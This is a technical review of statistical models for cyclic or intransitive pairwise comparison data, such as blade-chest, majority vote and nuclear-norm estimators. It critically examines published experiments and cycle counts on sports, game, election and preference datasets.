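In the non-linear network, the number of entries in each player's vector does not limit the rank of Y. Suppose a hundred players have one-entry vectors containing the numbers 1 to 100, and the network has a single unit of the kind used for the flats. If player i has the higher number, then M(i,j) = xᵢ − xⱼ + 1, which is the difference between their scores plus a fixed bonus of 1 for the favourite.

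The strengths can reproduce the difference of scores but not the bonus. The table of bonuses, with 1 for every favourite and −1 for every underdog, has rank 100. Even with the best choice of strengths, the low-rank formula needs a D of at least 49 to match this table. Yet the table has no cycles, and the network needs only one number per player.

Gu and colleagues refer to an explicit rank constraint, but neither the formula for their non-linear network nor the training objective contains one. They tried hidden layers of 8 to 512 units, although Y for a hundred players cannot have a rank above 100. What the network learns from limited data therefore depends on its size and training procedure, not on a chosen D. Someone who wants a rank constraint could use the version with the product, or replace the constraint with a convex one that is easier to fit.

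Other models have a clearer link between dimension and cycles. In *Distinguishing Feature Model for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons*, the outcome of a comparison depends on the feature that best separates the two items. The paper shows that three dimensions are enough to represent cycles of any length and identifies preferences that three dimensions cannot represent.

### The synthetic experiment

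To test the models on tables of known rank, Gu and colleagues gave 100 artificial players random blade and chest vectors with 1, 3, 5 or 7 entries. They computed M from these vectors without any strengths and used it to generate the matches. They trained the models on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 matches and used another 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They ran 10 trials for each rank and measured how often each model picked the winner of a test match.

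If the matches were spread evenly among the 4,950 pairs, 500 matches would cover about 10% of them and 2,000 about a third. Most test matches would then pair players who had not met in the training data. This is a harder test than Duan and colleagues' cross-validation.

All the models improved with more data. The new network and neural blade-chest were the most accurate, with similar results, followed by ordinary blade-chest and the model of Duan et al., with Bradley–Terry last. The two networks were also the most accurate on real data. Gu et al. put accuracy on the larger training sets at around 90%, but this is true only for tables of rank 1. For ranks 3, 5 and 7, every model stayed below 88%.

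Gu and colleagues conclude that their model is as expressive as blade-chest with several dimensions. Similar accuracy is weak evidence for this, because accuracy also depends on how a model is fitted. For example, ordinary blade-chest could represent every true table but was less accurate than the networks. At rank 7, the true vectors contain 1,400 numbers, which 500 matches cannot determine, so accuracy depends heavily on how each method estimates what the matches leave undetermined.

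The Bradley–Terry results raise a more serious doubt about what the experiment tested. The model's accuracy was above roughly 72% in every condition, which is surprisingly high for data that Gu and colleagues describe as fully intransitive. Reversing the sign of every number in a player's blade and chest vectors reverses all of that player's results. If the random vectors had been symmetric around zero, each player would have been as likely to have the reversed vectors as the original ones. Players could then be expected to beat about half the others, and a model with one score per player would have done little better than chance.

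The vectors were therefore probably not symmetric around zero. Gu and colleagues do not state how they drew them, but random numbers between 0 and 1 would be a natural choice. With such numbers, differences in score would account for six sevenths of the variance in M at every rank. The tables of rank 1 would contain no cycles, because every chest would be positive and the ratios b/c would rank the players. The experiment would then mostly have tested how well each method learns a ranking from few matches, rather than how well it learns cycles.

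## Estimating models with cycles: what can and cannot be guaranteed

The Bradley–Terry model is easy to fit because its log-likelihood is concave in the scores. A function is concave if its value at the average of any set of points is at least the average of its values at those points. Such a function has no separate peaks, so a procedure that keeps moving uphill reaches the best fit from any starting point. Models that compute the log-odds from item vectors lose this guarantee if they allow cycles.

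### Averaging around a cycle

Makhijani and Ugander prove that a win probability computed from item-level parameters cannot produce a cycle if its logarithm is concave. Let f(λ_A, λ_B) be the probability that A beats B, where λ_A and λ_B are the two items' lists of numbers. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability above one half. Now average the three pairs of inputs, (λ_A, λ_B), (λ_B, λ_C) and (λ_C, λ_A). Each item appears once in first place and once in second place, so both averages equal the same list, m = (λ_A + λ_B + λ_C)/3. If log f is concave, then

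log f(m,m) ≥ ⅓ [ log f(λ_A,λ_B) + log f(λ_B,λ_C) + log f(λ_C,λ_A) ] > log ½

But f(m,m) is the probability that an item beats an identical opponent, which must be ½. This contradiction rules out the cycle, and the same averaging works for cycles of any length. The published proof is longer because it averages two pairs at a time. It also lists two more conditions on f, one of which the Bradley–Terry model fails, but neither proof uses either condition.

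Rock, paper, scissors shows that the log-likelihood of the blade-chest model is not concave. Suppose the favourite in each pair won nine of ten comparisons. Placing the three items around a circle fits these results perfectly, with a log-likelihood of −9.8. Rotating the items by one place gives an equally good fit, and rotating them again gives a third. Averaging the three fits puts every item at the centre of the circle, where each item beats any other with probability one half and the log-likelihood falls to −20.8. A concave function could not be lower at the average than at all three points.

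The theorem also applies to models with shared parameters, such as the matrices of Duan and colleagues or the network weights of Gu and colleagues. If the log-likelihood were concave in all the parameters together, it would also be concave in the item vectors with the shared parameters held fixed, and the averaging argument would apply. A penalty can make the objective concave, but if it treats all items alike, coin tossing would then score at least as well on that objective as any cycle in the example above.

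Both fitting procedures may therefore stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the values improves the fit although a better fit exists elsewhere, and the result can depend heavily on the starting values. If all the blades and chests start at zero, the gradient for each blade is made up of opponents' chests, which are also zero, so gradient steps change only the strengths and end at the Bradley–Terry fit. In the model of Duan et al., all-zero vectors give both sides of every contest an equal chance of winning, and the gradient of the likelihood is zero. Duan et al. avoid this by using random starting values, but these can lead to different fits on different runs.

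The theorem does not imply that bad local optima are common. Makhijani and Ugander fitted each of their models five times and reached almost the same likelihood every time. That is mildly reassuring, although they used Nelder–Mead, a gradient-free method that often struggles with many parameters, and their largest dataset required 300 parameters. Two fits with the same likelihood may also disagree about pairs that nobody has compared.

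### Majority voting over three scores

Since no model of this type could give them a concave likelihood, Makhijani and Ugander chose one with few parameters and simple gradients. In the three-score version of their majority vote model, the item that wins on at least two scores wins the comparison. If i beats j on the three scores with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(i beats j) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

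The proof that the model allows cycles of any length starts with three items arranged like flats A, B and C, then adds new items one at a time, each halfway between the last item and the first. For example, a flat D halfway between C and A would score 2 for size, 2.5 for location and 1.5 for price. C beats D on location and price, and D beats A on the same two attributes.

However, the new gaps are only half as wide. With the flats' points tripled, A beats B 91% of the time, but C beats D and D beats A only 68% of the time. Doubling all the points again restores 91%. Each additional flat requires another doubling, so this construction needs very large scores to produce long, strong cycles.

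Giving each item its own distribution of performances, like a die with unusual numbers on its faces, can also produce cycles. Makhijani and Ugander cite a 1965 result that if the performances are independent, the lowest probability in the cycle that an item beats the next is at most 61.8% with three items, two thirds with four, and never above 75% with any number. The majority vote model has no such limit. A dice model whose parameters include each item's spread would not have a concave likelihood either.

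Makhijani and Ugander compared their majority vote model with blade-chest and a three-dimensional version of Causeur and Husson's map, giving each model three numbers per item. They measured the typical error in predicted win rates on seven sets of election data, a set of joke ratings and results from the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*. Majority vote had a smaller error than blade-chest in three elections and a larger one in four, and the two tied on the video game. On the jokes, majority vote reduced the error from 0.031 to 0.021.

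These results do not show whether allowing cycles improved the predictions, because the comparison left out the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In the fitted model for the video game, each character in the strongest three-character cycle beat the next with a probability of at least 59%, which is within the limit for three independent dice.

### Limiting the nuclear norm

The log-likelihood is concave if we treat the entries of M as the unknowns, because each term is the logarithm of a logistic function of one entry, which is concave, and sums of concave functions are concave. The theorem does not apply because each entry belongs to a pair of items, not to a single item. In the rock, paper, scissors example, the three rotated sets of vectors all give the same M, so averaging the matrices preserves the cycle.

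Without a restriction on M, though, the fitted model only reproduces the results for each observed pair and predicts nothing about unseen pairs. Limiting the rank of M would help, but it would make the problem non-convex again, because the average of two matrices of rank 2 can have rank 4. Lee and Chen instead limit the nuclear norm of M.

Any matrix can be written as a weighted sum of perpendicular rank-1 matrices of unit size, where the weights are its singular values. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and the nuclear norm, written ‖M‖\*, is their sum. In a skew-symmetric matrix, the non-zero singular values come in equal pairs. The softened rock, paper, scissors table has singular values of 3.8, 3.8 and 0, so its nuclear norm is 7.6.

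Lee and Chen's estimate is the matrix that solves

maximise ℓ(M) subject to Mᵀ = −M and ‖M‖\* ≤ Cn

where n is the number of items and C sets how complex the table may be. If M has rank 2k and no entry larger than c in size, a C of c√(2k) is large enough. The average of two matrices that satisfy the limit also satisfies it, so a suitable procedure can find the best fit from any starting point.

Lee and Chen alternate between two steps. They move M in a direction that increases the likelihood, and if the nuclear norm then exceeds its limit, they subtract the same amount from every singular value, setting any negative result to zero. They choose the amount so that the new singular values add up to the limit. If the limit for rock, paper, scissors were 5, the two singular values would shrink from 3.8 to 2.5 and each favourite's chance of winning would fall from 90% to 81%, which would preserve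 the cycle.

The limit on the nuclear norm of M also shrinks ordinary differences in strength. For a Bradley–Terry table, the smallest C that avoids any change is twice the standard deviation of the scores. An analyst could avoid this shrinkage by writing M as a difference of scores plus a second matrix and limiting only the second matrix's nuclear norm. The problem would still be concave, and it would be close to the low-rank formula of Gu and colleagues, but with a convex limit instead of their rank limit.

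### The error bound and its conditions

Lee and Chen prove that, with a probability that approaches one as n grows, the average squared error in the win probabilities is at most

κ C / √(pn)

where p is the rate at which pairs meet and κ is a constant that does not depend on n. The product pn is roughly the number of opponents per item. Quadrupling it halves the bound. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate for every table within the limit, apart from the constant. A method that makes stronger assumptions, such as the Bradley–Terry model, can still do better on tables that satisfy them.

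The guarantee requires p to be at least on the order of log(n)/n. For 1,000 items, that is about 0.7% of pairs, or seven opponents per item, although the theorem does not specify the constant factor. With much less data, the items probably fall into groups with no comparisons between them. At the minimum density, the bound shrinks slowly as n grows. Going from a thousand items to a million doubles log(n), which reduces the bound by less than a third.

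The bound also covers only the average over all pairs, so it does not guarantee the right favourite in any particular pair or the right number of cycles. Lee and Chen obtain a guarantee for every entry of M at once, but only if M is exactly low-rank and p is at least of the order of log(n)/n^(1/3). For 1,000 items, that is about 70% of pairs, a hundred times the density required for the bound on the average.

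The main theorem assumes that all pairs meet at similar rates. Tournament players would not satisfy this assumption, because they meet more often the further they advance. Another version of the theorem drops the assumption but has a different error rate.

In simulations with 500 to 2,000 items, the method was more accurate than Bradley–Terry in every setting and improved as items were added, while Bradley–Terry's accuracy barely changed. These simulations were very unfavourable to Bradley–Terry because the random tables had no separate strengths, so no item was expected to be better than another overall. Lee and Chen also set C to match the true nuclear norm, which an analyst would not know.

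### StarCraft II and tennis

Lee and Chen tested the method on professional matches in the strategy game *StarCraft II* from 2010 to 2016 and on men's professional tennis from 2000 to 2018. They held back 30% of the matches for testing and chose C using a separate validation set.

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs of players who met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
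| Chosen C | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| Winners picked by the nuclear-norm model | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Winners picked by Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

Lee and Chen suggest that professional tennis players have few weaknesses for an opponent to exploit, so a ranking describes them well. Shrinkage of the strengths may also have contributed. A Bradley–Terry table fits within a C of 0.43 only if the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which gives a player one standard deviation above average only a 55% chance of beating an average one.

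The substantial gain of 5.3 percentage points in StarCraft II may not come entirely from cycles. The model does not use match dates, and players improve and decline over six years. If A beats B in 2011, B beats C in 2013 and C beats A in 2015, the combined record looks circular even if a ranking was correct each year. Because the split was random, test matches could come from the same period as a pair's training matches, which would improve the test results of a model that had fitted these temporary differences.

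The paper also reports log-likelihoods on the test matches, which favour the same model in each game, but their scale is puzzling. The Bradley–Terry figure for tennis, −322,483, would be worse than coin tossing even if every pair in the training data had met 23 times, the maximum for any pair. The accuracy figures are therefore easier to interpret.

Lee and Chen also report that the fitted StarCraft II model violates stochastic transitivity in 70% of all triples of players. They count a triple as a violation if player k is favoured to beat player j, but a third player i does at least as well against k as against j. Apart from ties, these are violations of strong stochastic transitivity, and they are much more common than majority cycles. For example, the earlier triple with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 counts as a violation but contains no majority cycle.

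In a random table, where the log-odds for each pair came independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero, a quarter of all triples would be majority cycles. The other three quarters would satisfy strong transitivity only if the contest between the best and worst players was the most lopsided, which would happen a third of the time. Overall, 75% of triples would violate strong transitivity, but only a third of those violations would be cycles. The 70% figure is therefore not enough to determine how many majority cycles the fitted table contains.

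Most of these triples also include at least two players who never met each other. If the 1.9% of pairs that were observed were spread at random, all three pairs would have met in only about 9,000 of the 1.25 billion triples. The real number is probably higher, because players who share opponents are more likely to meet, but the 70% still comes mostly from the model's extrapolations.

### Group bonuses in baseball

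Spearing and colleagues take a Bayesian approach that does not depend on finding one best fit. Their model is

M(i,j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + θᵢⱼ

where r is a team's skill and θᵢⱼ is a bonus for a particular matchup. Besides sorting the pairs into groups that share a bonus, they sort the teams into a small number of skill levels. Each bonus has a positive and a negative version, and one further group of pairs has no bonus.

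The numbers of levels are also unknown. Reversible-jump Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that can move between models of different sizes, repeatedly adjusts the levels, moves teams and pairs between groups, and splits or merges groups. This produces a large sample of plausible models, which shows how uncertain each probability is. If there are multiple peaks, the sampler may still take a very long time to move from one to another.

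Even with groups, different combinations of skills and bonuses can produce the same probabilities. Spearing and colleagues resolve this by setting the bonus to zero in every matchup of one reference team. If rock is the reference in the softened game, its skill is 0, paper's is 2.2 and scissors' is −2.2, and the bonus for paper against scissors is −6.6. The whole cycle then shows up in the paper–scissors bonus. For a more balanced picture, they report how far each fitted log-odds departs from a Bradley–Terry fit. In this game, the difference is 2.2 for each favourite.

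The choice of reference also affects how simple a pattern looks. Suppose a league of 15 teams follows the Bradley–Terry model except for one odd matchup between teams 2 and 3. Only one pair needs a bonus if team 1 is the reference, but 13 pairs need one if team 2 is.

Spearing and colleagues fitted the model separately to nine seasons of American League baseball, from 2010 to 2018. Teams in the same division met about 20 times a season, and other pairs met five to seven times. For 2018, the data clearly favoured a single size of bonus, and the Bradley–Terry model's probability fell from a prior of 14% to an estimated posterior of zero.

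They also tested predictions on a random 30% of each season's games, repeating the split 100 times. They scored the models by log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual winner. Their model had a lower log-loss than Bradley–Terry, blade-chest and majority vote in all nine seasons. They left out the model of Duan et al. because some of its settings required subjective choices.

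Over all nine seasons, the average log-loss was about 0.676 for Bradley–Terry and 0.646 for the new model, compared with 0.693 for coin tossing. The new model's improvement on coin tossing was 2.8 times that of Bradley–Terry, but the typical probability given to the actual winner rose only from about 51% to 52%.

Even so, the gain is surprisingly large for baseball. When contests are close, an exactly known bonus of θ reduces the log-loss by about θ²/8. If bonuses explain the whole gain over Bradley–Terry, their typical size must be at least 0.5, enough to make one of two equal teams a 62% favourite. Matchups would then matter about as much as differences in overall quality, and the model would have to learn most of the bonuses from four or five training games each. Some of the gain may come from grouping the skills, which reduces overfitting.

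If two teams never play each other, the model also cannot use their results against other teams to estimate the specific bonus between them, whereas blade-chest can.

### Strengths plus a few cycles

Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* builds on the earlier split of M into score differences and a cyclic remainder. For three items, the cyclic part of each link is a third of the sum of the log-odds round the loop. If A's log-odds against B are 2, B's against C are 2 and A's against C are 1, the sum from A to B to C and back to A is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The cyclic part of each link is therefore 1, and subtracting it leaves log-odds that match scores of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

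A is still the favourite over C, as in the earlier example with three items on a circle. To see when a majority cycle appears, let α be the gap between neighbouring scores and β the cyclic part:

M(A,B) = M(B,C) = α + β and M(A,C) = 2α − β

With β fixed at 1, the outcome depends on α:

| α | A beats B, and B beats C | A beats C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | Majority cycle |
| 0.25 | 78% | 38% | Majority cycle |
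| 0.5 | 82% | 50% | A and C tie |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | Ranking A, B, C, but strong transitivity fails |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | Strong transitivity holds |

If the cyclic part runs from A to B to C and back to A, it produces a majority cycle only if α is below β/2. Singh and Davidov consider only this direction. If it runs from A to C to B and back to A, it has to reverse two small majorities instead of one large one, and a majority cycle appears whenever α is below β. With α = 0.75 and β = 1, for example, only the second direction produces a cycle. Whether preferences are cyclic therefore depends on the direction of the cyclic part as well as its size.

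With more items, Singh and Davidov describe the cyclic part as a sum of three-item cycles. This sum is usually not unique. For example, the cycle through items 2, 3 and 4 equals the cycle through 1, 2 and 3 plus the one through 1, 3 and 4 minus the one through 1, 2 and 4. They assume that only a few cycles are present, so they look for the sum with the fewest cycles.

Their procedure tests each pair for a non-zero cyclic part and marks the pairs where it finds one. It then adds the triples in which all three pairs are marked, followed by those with two marked pairs and then those with one, and stops once a test detects no remaining lack of fit. As the number of comparisons per pair grows, the probability that the selected cycles can reproduce the true cyclic part approaches one. Finding exactly the right cycles requires further conditions, including that no two of them share more than one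 item.

These guarantees apply when every pair of items has been compared and each comparison gives a margin, such as a difference in goals, instead of just a winner. The fit is then ordinary least squares. For wins and losses, the log-likelihood would still be concave once an analyst has chosen the cycles, because M is linear in the scores and the size of each cycle. Choosing the cycles is the difficult step, since even 20 items contain 1,140 triples.

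Singh and Davidov applied the procedure to the 2022–23 English Premier League football season, using differences in expected goals, a measure of the quality of each team's chances. A test rejected the model with scores alone (p < 0.001), and the procedure selected three cycles. Based on the fitted scores and cycle sizes, two are majority cycles. In one, Aston Villa is the favourite over Brighton, Brighton over West Ham, and West Ham over Aston Villa. Chelsea, Liverpool and Manchester United form the other. The third cycle makes Leeds the favourite over Leicester and narrows Manchester City's advantage over Leicester from about 1.5 expected goals to 0.4, but it is not a majority cycle because City remains the favourite over both teams.

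Each pair of teams met only twice, so the evidence for these cycles is weak. The lasso, a standard alternative for selecting terms, chose no cycles. In simulations with 30 comparisons per pair, the procedure was nearly as accurate as if the true cycles had been known, but the simulated tables contained only a few cycles, as the method assumes.

Okahara and colleagues apply the same split to wins and losses without choosing particular cycles. Their prior pulls most of the cyclic part towards zero but lets components stay large when the data strongly support them. The fitted model gives a probability that the whole table has no majority cycles, apart from ties. This probability was 63% for 503 contests among nine guanacos, which are wild relatives of the llama, and effectively zero for 10,693 fights among ten canaries.

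In a simulation by Okahara and colleagues with ten items and 20 comparisons per pair, their model's 95% intervals contained the true log-odds 93% of the time, compared with 67% for the model of Spearing and colleagues. Okahara and colleagues' method took about a second, while the other took more than ten minutes. They generated the data from their own model, in which pairs do not fall into groups, so the test favoured their method. Its speed also depends on the small number of items, because the cyclic part of the model has 36 free parameters for ten items but 4,851 for a hundred.

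## How many cycles the data contain, and how much prediction improves

A model that allows cycles is worth its extra parameters only if real comparisons contain cycles and representing them improves its predictions. Duan and colleagues counted the three-item cycles in seven public datasets, then measured how often each model correctly predicted the winner of comparisons held out of its training data.

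### The published counts

| Dataset | Items | Results per possible pair | Loops of three that are cyclic | Items in at least one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SushiA | 10 kinds of sushi | 2,222 | 0% | 0 |
| SushiB | 100 kinds of sushi | 5.1 | 26.87% | 92 |
| Jester | 100 jokes | 180 | 1.77% | 97 |
| MovieLens | 1,682 films | 0.10 | 0.19% | 1,130 |
| Election A5 | 16 candidates | 369 | 0.44% | 6 |
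| Street Fighter | 35 characters | 8.4 | 23.86% | 34 |
| Dota | 757 players | 0.04 | 97.58% | 550 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that cycles are widespread, because more than half the items in five of the seven datasets belong to at least one cycle. An item can easily meet this criterion even when cycles are rare. Each of the 100 jokes, for example, belongs to 4,851 triples, so almost every joke would be in a cycle even if only one triple in a thousand were cyclic.

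Gu and colleagues repeat all these figures except the one for Jester. They add four more elections, with shares from 0% to 8.18%, and the battle game *Pokémon*, with 78.58%.

### The chance benchmark

If a coin decides every comparison, a quarter of all triples are cyclic on average. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out the largest number of cyclic triples, or circular triads, that a complete set of results can contain. Every triple that is not cyclic has one item that beats the other two. An item with s wins plays this part in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so for n items

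number of cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The number is largest when all items win equally often, or as nearly so as possible. The maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. As a share of all triples, it falls quickly towards a quarter:

| Items | Highest possible share of cyclic triples |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 33.3% |
| 35 | 27.3% |
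| 100 | 25.8% |
| 757 | 25.1% |

When there are many items, deciding each comparison by coin toss produces nearly as many cycles as possible. Counting longer cycles may not help, since *On the number of 5-cycles in a tournament* (2014) proves the same for cycles of five items.

Kendall and Babington Smith also defined a coefficient of consistency, which is one minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the maximum possible number. It equals one for a perfect ranking and zero for the most cyclic results possible. R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, a manual page for statistical software, includes their example of a dog that chose between six foods in fifteen pairs. The dog's choices contain five cyclic triples out of a possible eight, which gives a coefficient of 0.375. Coin tossing would also produce five on average, although the manual page describes the dog's choices as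 moderately consistent. Four of the five cycles depend on the dog's choice of apple over meat.

### Figures that exceed the maximum

Duan and colleagues divide the number of cyclic loops by the number of directed loops, which is twice the number of triples because each triple can run in two directions. In a complete table without ties, at most one of a triple's two loops can be cyclic. The expected score would therefore be 12.5% if coin tosses decided every comparison, and no table of 100 items could exceed 12.9%. The figures for SushiB and Street Fighter are about twice the maximum this definition allows.

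The published figures may instead be shares of triples. The Street Fighter figure would then be possible and close to the coin-tossing level, but the SushiB figure would still be above its maximum of 25.8%. The actual limit is lower, because eight of the 100 kinds of sushi belong to no cycle, and the other 92 can form at most 32,430 cyclic triples, or 20.1% of all triples. The published figure for one of the elections added by Gu and colleagues, 8.18%, is also too high, because only eight of the 13 candidates belong to a cycle, which limits the share to 7.0%.

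The Bradley–Terry model predicts the winner correctly 66% of the time on SushiB, which also makes so many real cycles unlikely. If preferences were close to the cyclic maximum, each kind of sushi would be preferred to about half the others, and a single score for each would be of little use in predicting the winner.

Ties and missing pairs may explain some of the discrepancies. SushiB has only about five comparisons per pair, so many pairs are probably tied or missing. Dota's matches can cover at most 3.6% of the pairs. If those pairs were spread at random, only about 3,500 of the 72 million triples would have results for all three pairs, so 97.58% cannot be a share of all triples.

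The cycle rate might instead be the share of cycles among triples in which all three pairs have been compared. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends this measure for sparse data and shows that it is unbiased if the pairs to compare are chosen at random. But if coin tosses decided the results, the expected rate would still be 25%, and it is hard to imagine a game in which nearly every triple of players forms a cycle.

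A simpler guess is that the count treated two players who never met as tied, and treated a tie as a win in both directions. The Dota figure would then require only 1.6% of pairs to have a winner, and the *Pokémon* figure about 15%. The *Pokémon* matches could cover up to 15.6% of pairs, so both figures are possible. But if the guess were right, every Dota player would belong to a loop, while the table lists only 550, and MovieLens, which is also sparse, would score above 85% instead of 0.19%.

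The MovieLens figure is therefore no better evidence that cycles are rare. If its comparisons were spread at random, at most 0.1% of all triples would have results for all three pairs. The cyclic triples, at 0.19% of all triples, could be a large share of those with complete results.

### Cycles from a plain ranking

Comparison results can contain many cycles even if a single ranking determines the favourite in every pair. In *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) study a model in which the better item wins each comparison with the same probability p. If each pair is compared once, any three items form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). When p is 0.6, an average of 24% of triples are cyclic, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. The average is 21% when p is 0.7 and 9% when p is 0.9.

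The coefficient of consistency therefore measures both how one-sided the comparisons are and how cyclic the preferences are. In this model, it approaches (2p − 1)² as the number of items grows. When p is 60%, that limit is only 0.04, even though the underlying preferences contain no cycles.

More comparisons per pair reduce these false cycles slowly. If the better Street Fighter character in every pair had a 55% chance of winning each match, it would win the majority of nine matches, slightly more than the dataset's average per pair, only 62% of the time. In that case, 23.5% of triples would appear cyclic, close to the published figure of 23.86%.

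Items that are almost equally good can form false cycles even with hundreds of comparisons per pair. A false cycle requires three items whose scores are close together relative to the sampling error. If the scores in a Bradley–Terry model are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and each pair has m independent comparisons, the share of triples that appear cyclic is roughly 0.55/(ms²) for large m.

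Judging by the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry model, s is about 0.47 for Jester and 0.60 for Election A5. Noise alone would then make about 1.4% of the joke triples and 0.4% of the candidate triples cyclic, close to the published 1.77% and 0.44%, so the counts alone do not establish that either dataset contains a majority cycle. The cycles could still be real. If the published figures are shares of directed loops, the shares of triples are twice as high. And if the same people judged all three items, the comparisons are not independent, and noise could produce as few as a third of the cycles estimated here.

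### Testing against a transitive model

Kendall's classical test asks whether the number of cyclic triples differs from what random choice would produce. A significant shortage of cycles shows that people did not choose at random, but it leaves open whether the remaining cycles are real. An analyst needs to compare the count with a transitive model instead:

1. Fit a transitive model, such as Bradley–Terry, to the data.
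2. Use the fitted probabilities to simulate a new dataset with the same number of comparisons for each pair, including pairs with none.
3. Count the cycles in the simulated data by the same rules as in the real data, with the same treatment of ties.
4. Repeat this many times and check whether the real count is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

The choice of denominator doesn't matter when comparing the real and simulated counts, because both use the same one. If the comparisons come from people's rankings, the simulation should also draw whole rankings, or it will overstate the noise.

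A high count of cycles could still mean only that the analyst fitted the wrong transitive model. Score models can fit even transitive preferences badly, as with the four cars of Shah and colleagues. A ranking with more near-ties than the fitted model allows would also produce more false cycles. No count can rule out every ranking, because a ranking in which every favourite wins 50.1% of the time produces about as many cycles as coin tossing.

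Other tests use the size of each win rate instead of only counting majorities. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, fit one score per item to data with margins, such as points in basketball. They sum the squared gaps between the observed and fitted margins and compare the total with its simulated distribution under the score model. The test detects cyclic structure much more often than a test based on Kendall and Babington Smith's count. It has no power if the compared pairs contain no closed loop, because scores can then fit every average margin exactly. Singh and Davidov found persistent cyclic structure in data from the National Basketball Association.

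Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, study how large a departure from a given score model must be before any test can detect it reliably. If every pair of n items has k comparisons, this threshold is proportional to 1/√(nk), where nk is roughly the number of comparisons per item. Jester has about 60 times as many comparisons per item as Street Fighter, so it could reveal departures about eight times smaller.

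Rejecting a score model does not establish a majority cycle, which takes more evidence. Singh and Davidov's earlier paper on cyclicality tests a single triple by adding the three average margins around the loop and dividing by the standard error. If each item beats the next 60% of the time, the test, applied to log-odds, needs about 33 comparisons per pair to reject a sum of zero at the 5% level, while showing that each of the three majorities is real takes about 68. An analyst who tests all 161,700 triples of 100 items at the 5% level should expect about 8,000 false positives.

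Tests of weak stochastic transitivity, such as the one Iverson and Falmagne used on Tversky's data, do not assume a score model. They treat transitivity as true unless the data contradict it, so a small dataset usually passes. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that passing is not evidence of transitivity, and instead assumes that weak transitivity fails unless the data show that it holds.

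If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of comparisons, Toyoda's test needs about 106 comparisons per pair to confirm transitivity at the 5% level. With more than three items, every triple has to pass the test. The SushiB and Street Fighter datasets have about five and eight results per pair, which is too few to establish either transitivity or cycles for most triples.

### Accuracy in Duan and colleagues' experiments

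Duan and colleagues trained each model on one of three random parts of the data, used another to choose its settings, and measured how often it predicted the winner in the third. They left out MovieLens and Dota because too few pairs had been compared.

They also tested a naïve method that picks whichever item in a pair won more of the training comparisons between the two, ignoring all other pairs. The figures after ± show the variation they report.

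| Dataset | Naïve method | Bradley–Terry | Blade-chest | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SushiA | 0.6549 ± 0.0044 | 0.6549 ± 0.0021 | 0.6551 ± 0.0038 | 0.6551 ± 0.0027 |
| SushiB | 0.6466 ± 0.0042 | 0.6582 ± 0.0077 | 0.6591 ± 0.0051 | 0.6593 ± 0.0058 |
| Jester | 0.6216 ± 0.0006 | 0.6236 ± 0.0028 | 0.6242 ± 0.0035 | 0.6243 ± 0.0019 |
| Election A5 | 0.6507 ± 0.0031 | 0.6531 ± 0.0038 | 0.6533 ± 0.0043 | 0.6535 ± 0.0055 |
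| Street Fighter | 0.5297 ± 0.0102 | 0.5329 ± 0.0044 | 0.5329 ± 0.0062 | 0.5355 ± 0.0080 |

The differences in these results are too small to show that the new model is better, though Duan and colleagues present them as superior performance. Its largest gain over blade-chest is 0.0026, in Street Fighter, where the reported variation is 0.0080. On SushiB the gain is 0.0002, or about two comparisons in a test set of 8,333. The new model's gains over Bradley–Terry range from 0.0002 to 0.0026. It never does worse than the others, which is mildly encouraging.

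The naïve method can represent any cycle, yet it never beats Bradley–Terry. On SushiB and Street Fighter this could be due to noise, since the method had fewer than three training comparisons per pair. On Jester and Election A5 it had about 60 and 120 per pair and still did slightly worse. If strong majority cycles were common in those datasets, representing them should have improved its predictions somewhat.

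### Accuracy in Gu and colleagues' experiments

Gu and colleagues trained on half the matches, used 20% for validation and tested on the remaining 30%. They repeated the random split three times, and the table shows the mean accuracies. The standard deviations are at most 0.0025 for the new network but reach 0.0171 for blade-chest on Street Fighter.

| Dataset | Bradley–Terry | Blade-chest | Model of Duan et al. | New network |
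|---|---|---|---|---|
| SushiA | 0.6525 | 0.6546 | 0.6560 | 0.6632 |
| SushiB | 0.6257 | 0.6235 | 0.6414 | 0.6563 |
| MovieLens | 0.6785 | 0.6792 | 0.6789 | 0.6973 |
| Election A5 | 0.6478 | 0.6489 | 0.6494 | 0.6560 |
| Election A9 | 0.6028 | 0.6096 | 0.6047 | 0.6175 |
| Election A17 | 0.5189 | 0.5305 | 0.5296 | 0.5598 |
| Election A48 | 0.5993 | 0.6001 | 0.5996 | 0.6056 |
| Election A81 | 0.6013 | 0.6018 | 0.6011 | 0.6194 |
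| Street Fighter | 0.5079 | 0.5181 | 0.5358 | 0.5496 |
| Dota | 0.6334 | 0.6432 | 0.6420 | 0.6485 |
| Pokémon | 0.8157 | 0.8495 | 0.8187 | 0.8949 |

The new network beats Bradley–Terry on every dataset, by 0.6 to 7.9 percentage points. The neural version of blade-chest does almost as well, always within 0.25 points of the new network. Gu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to using a neural network.

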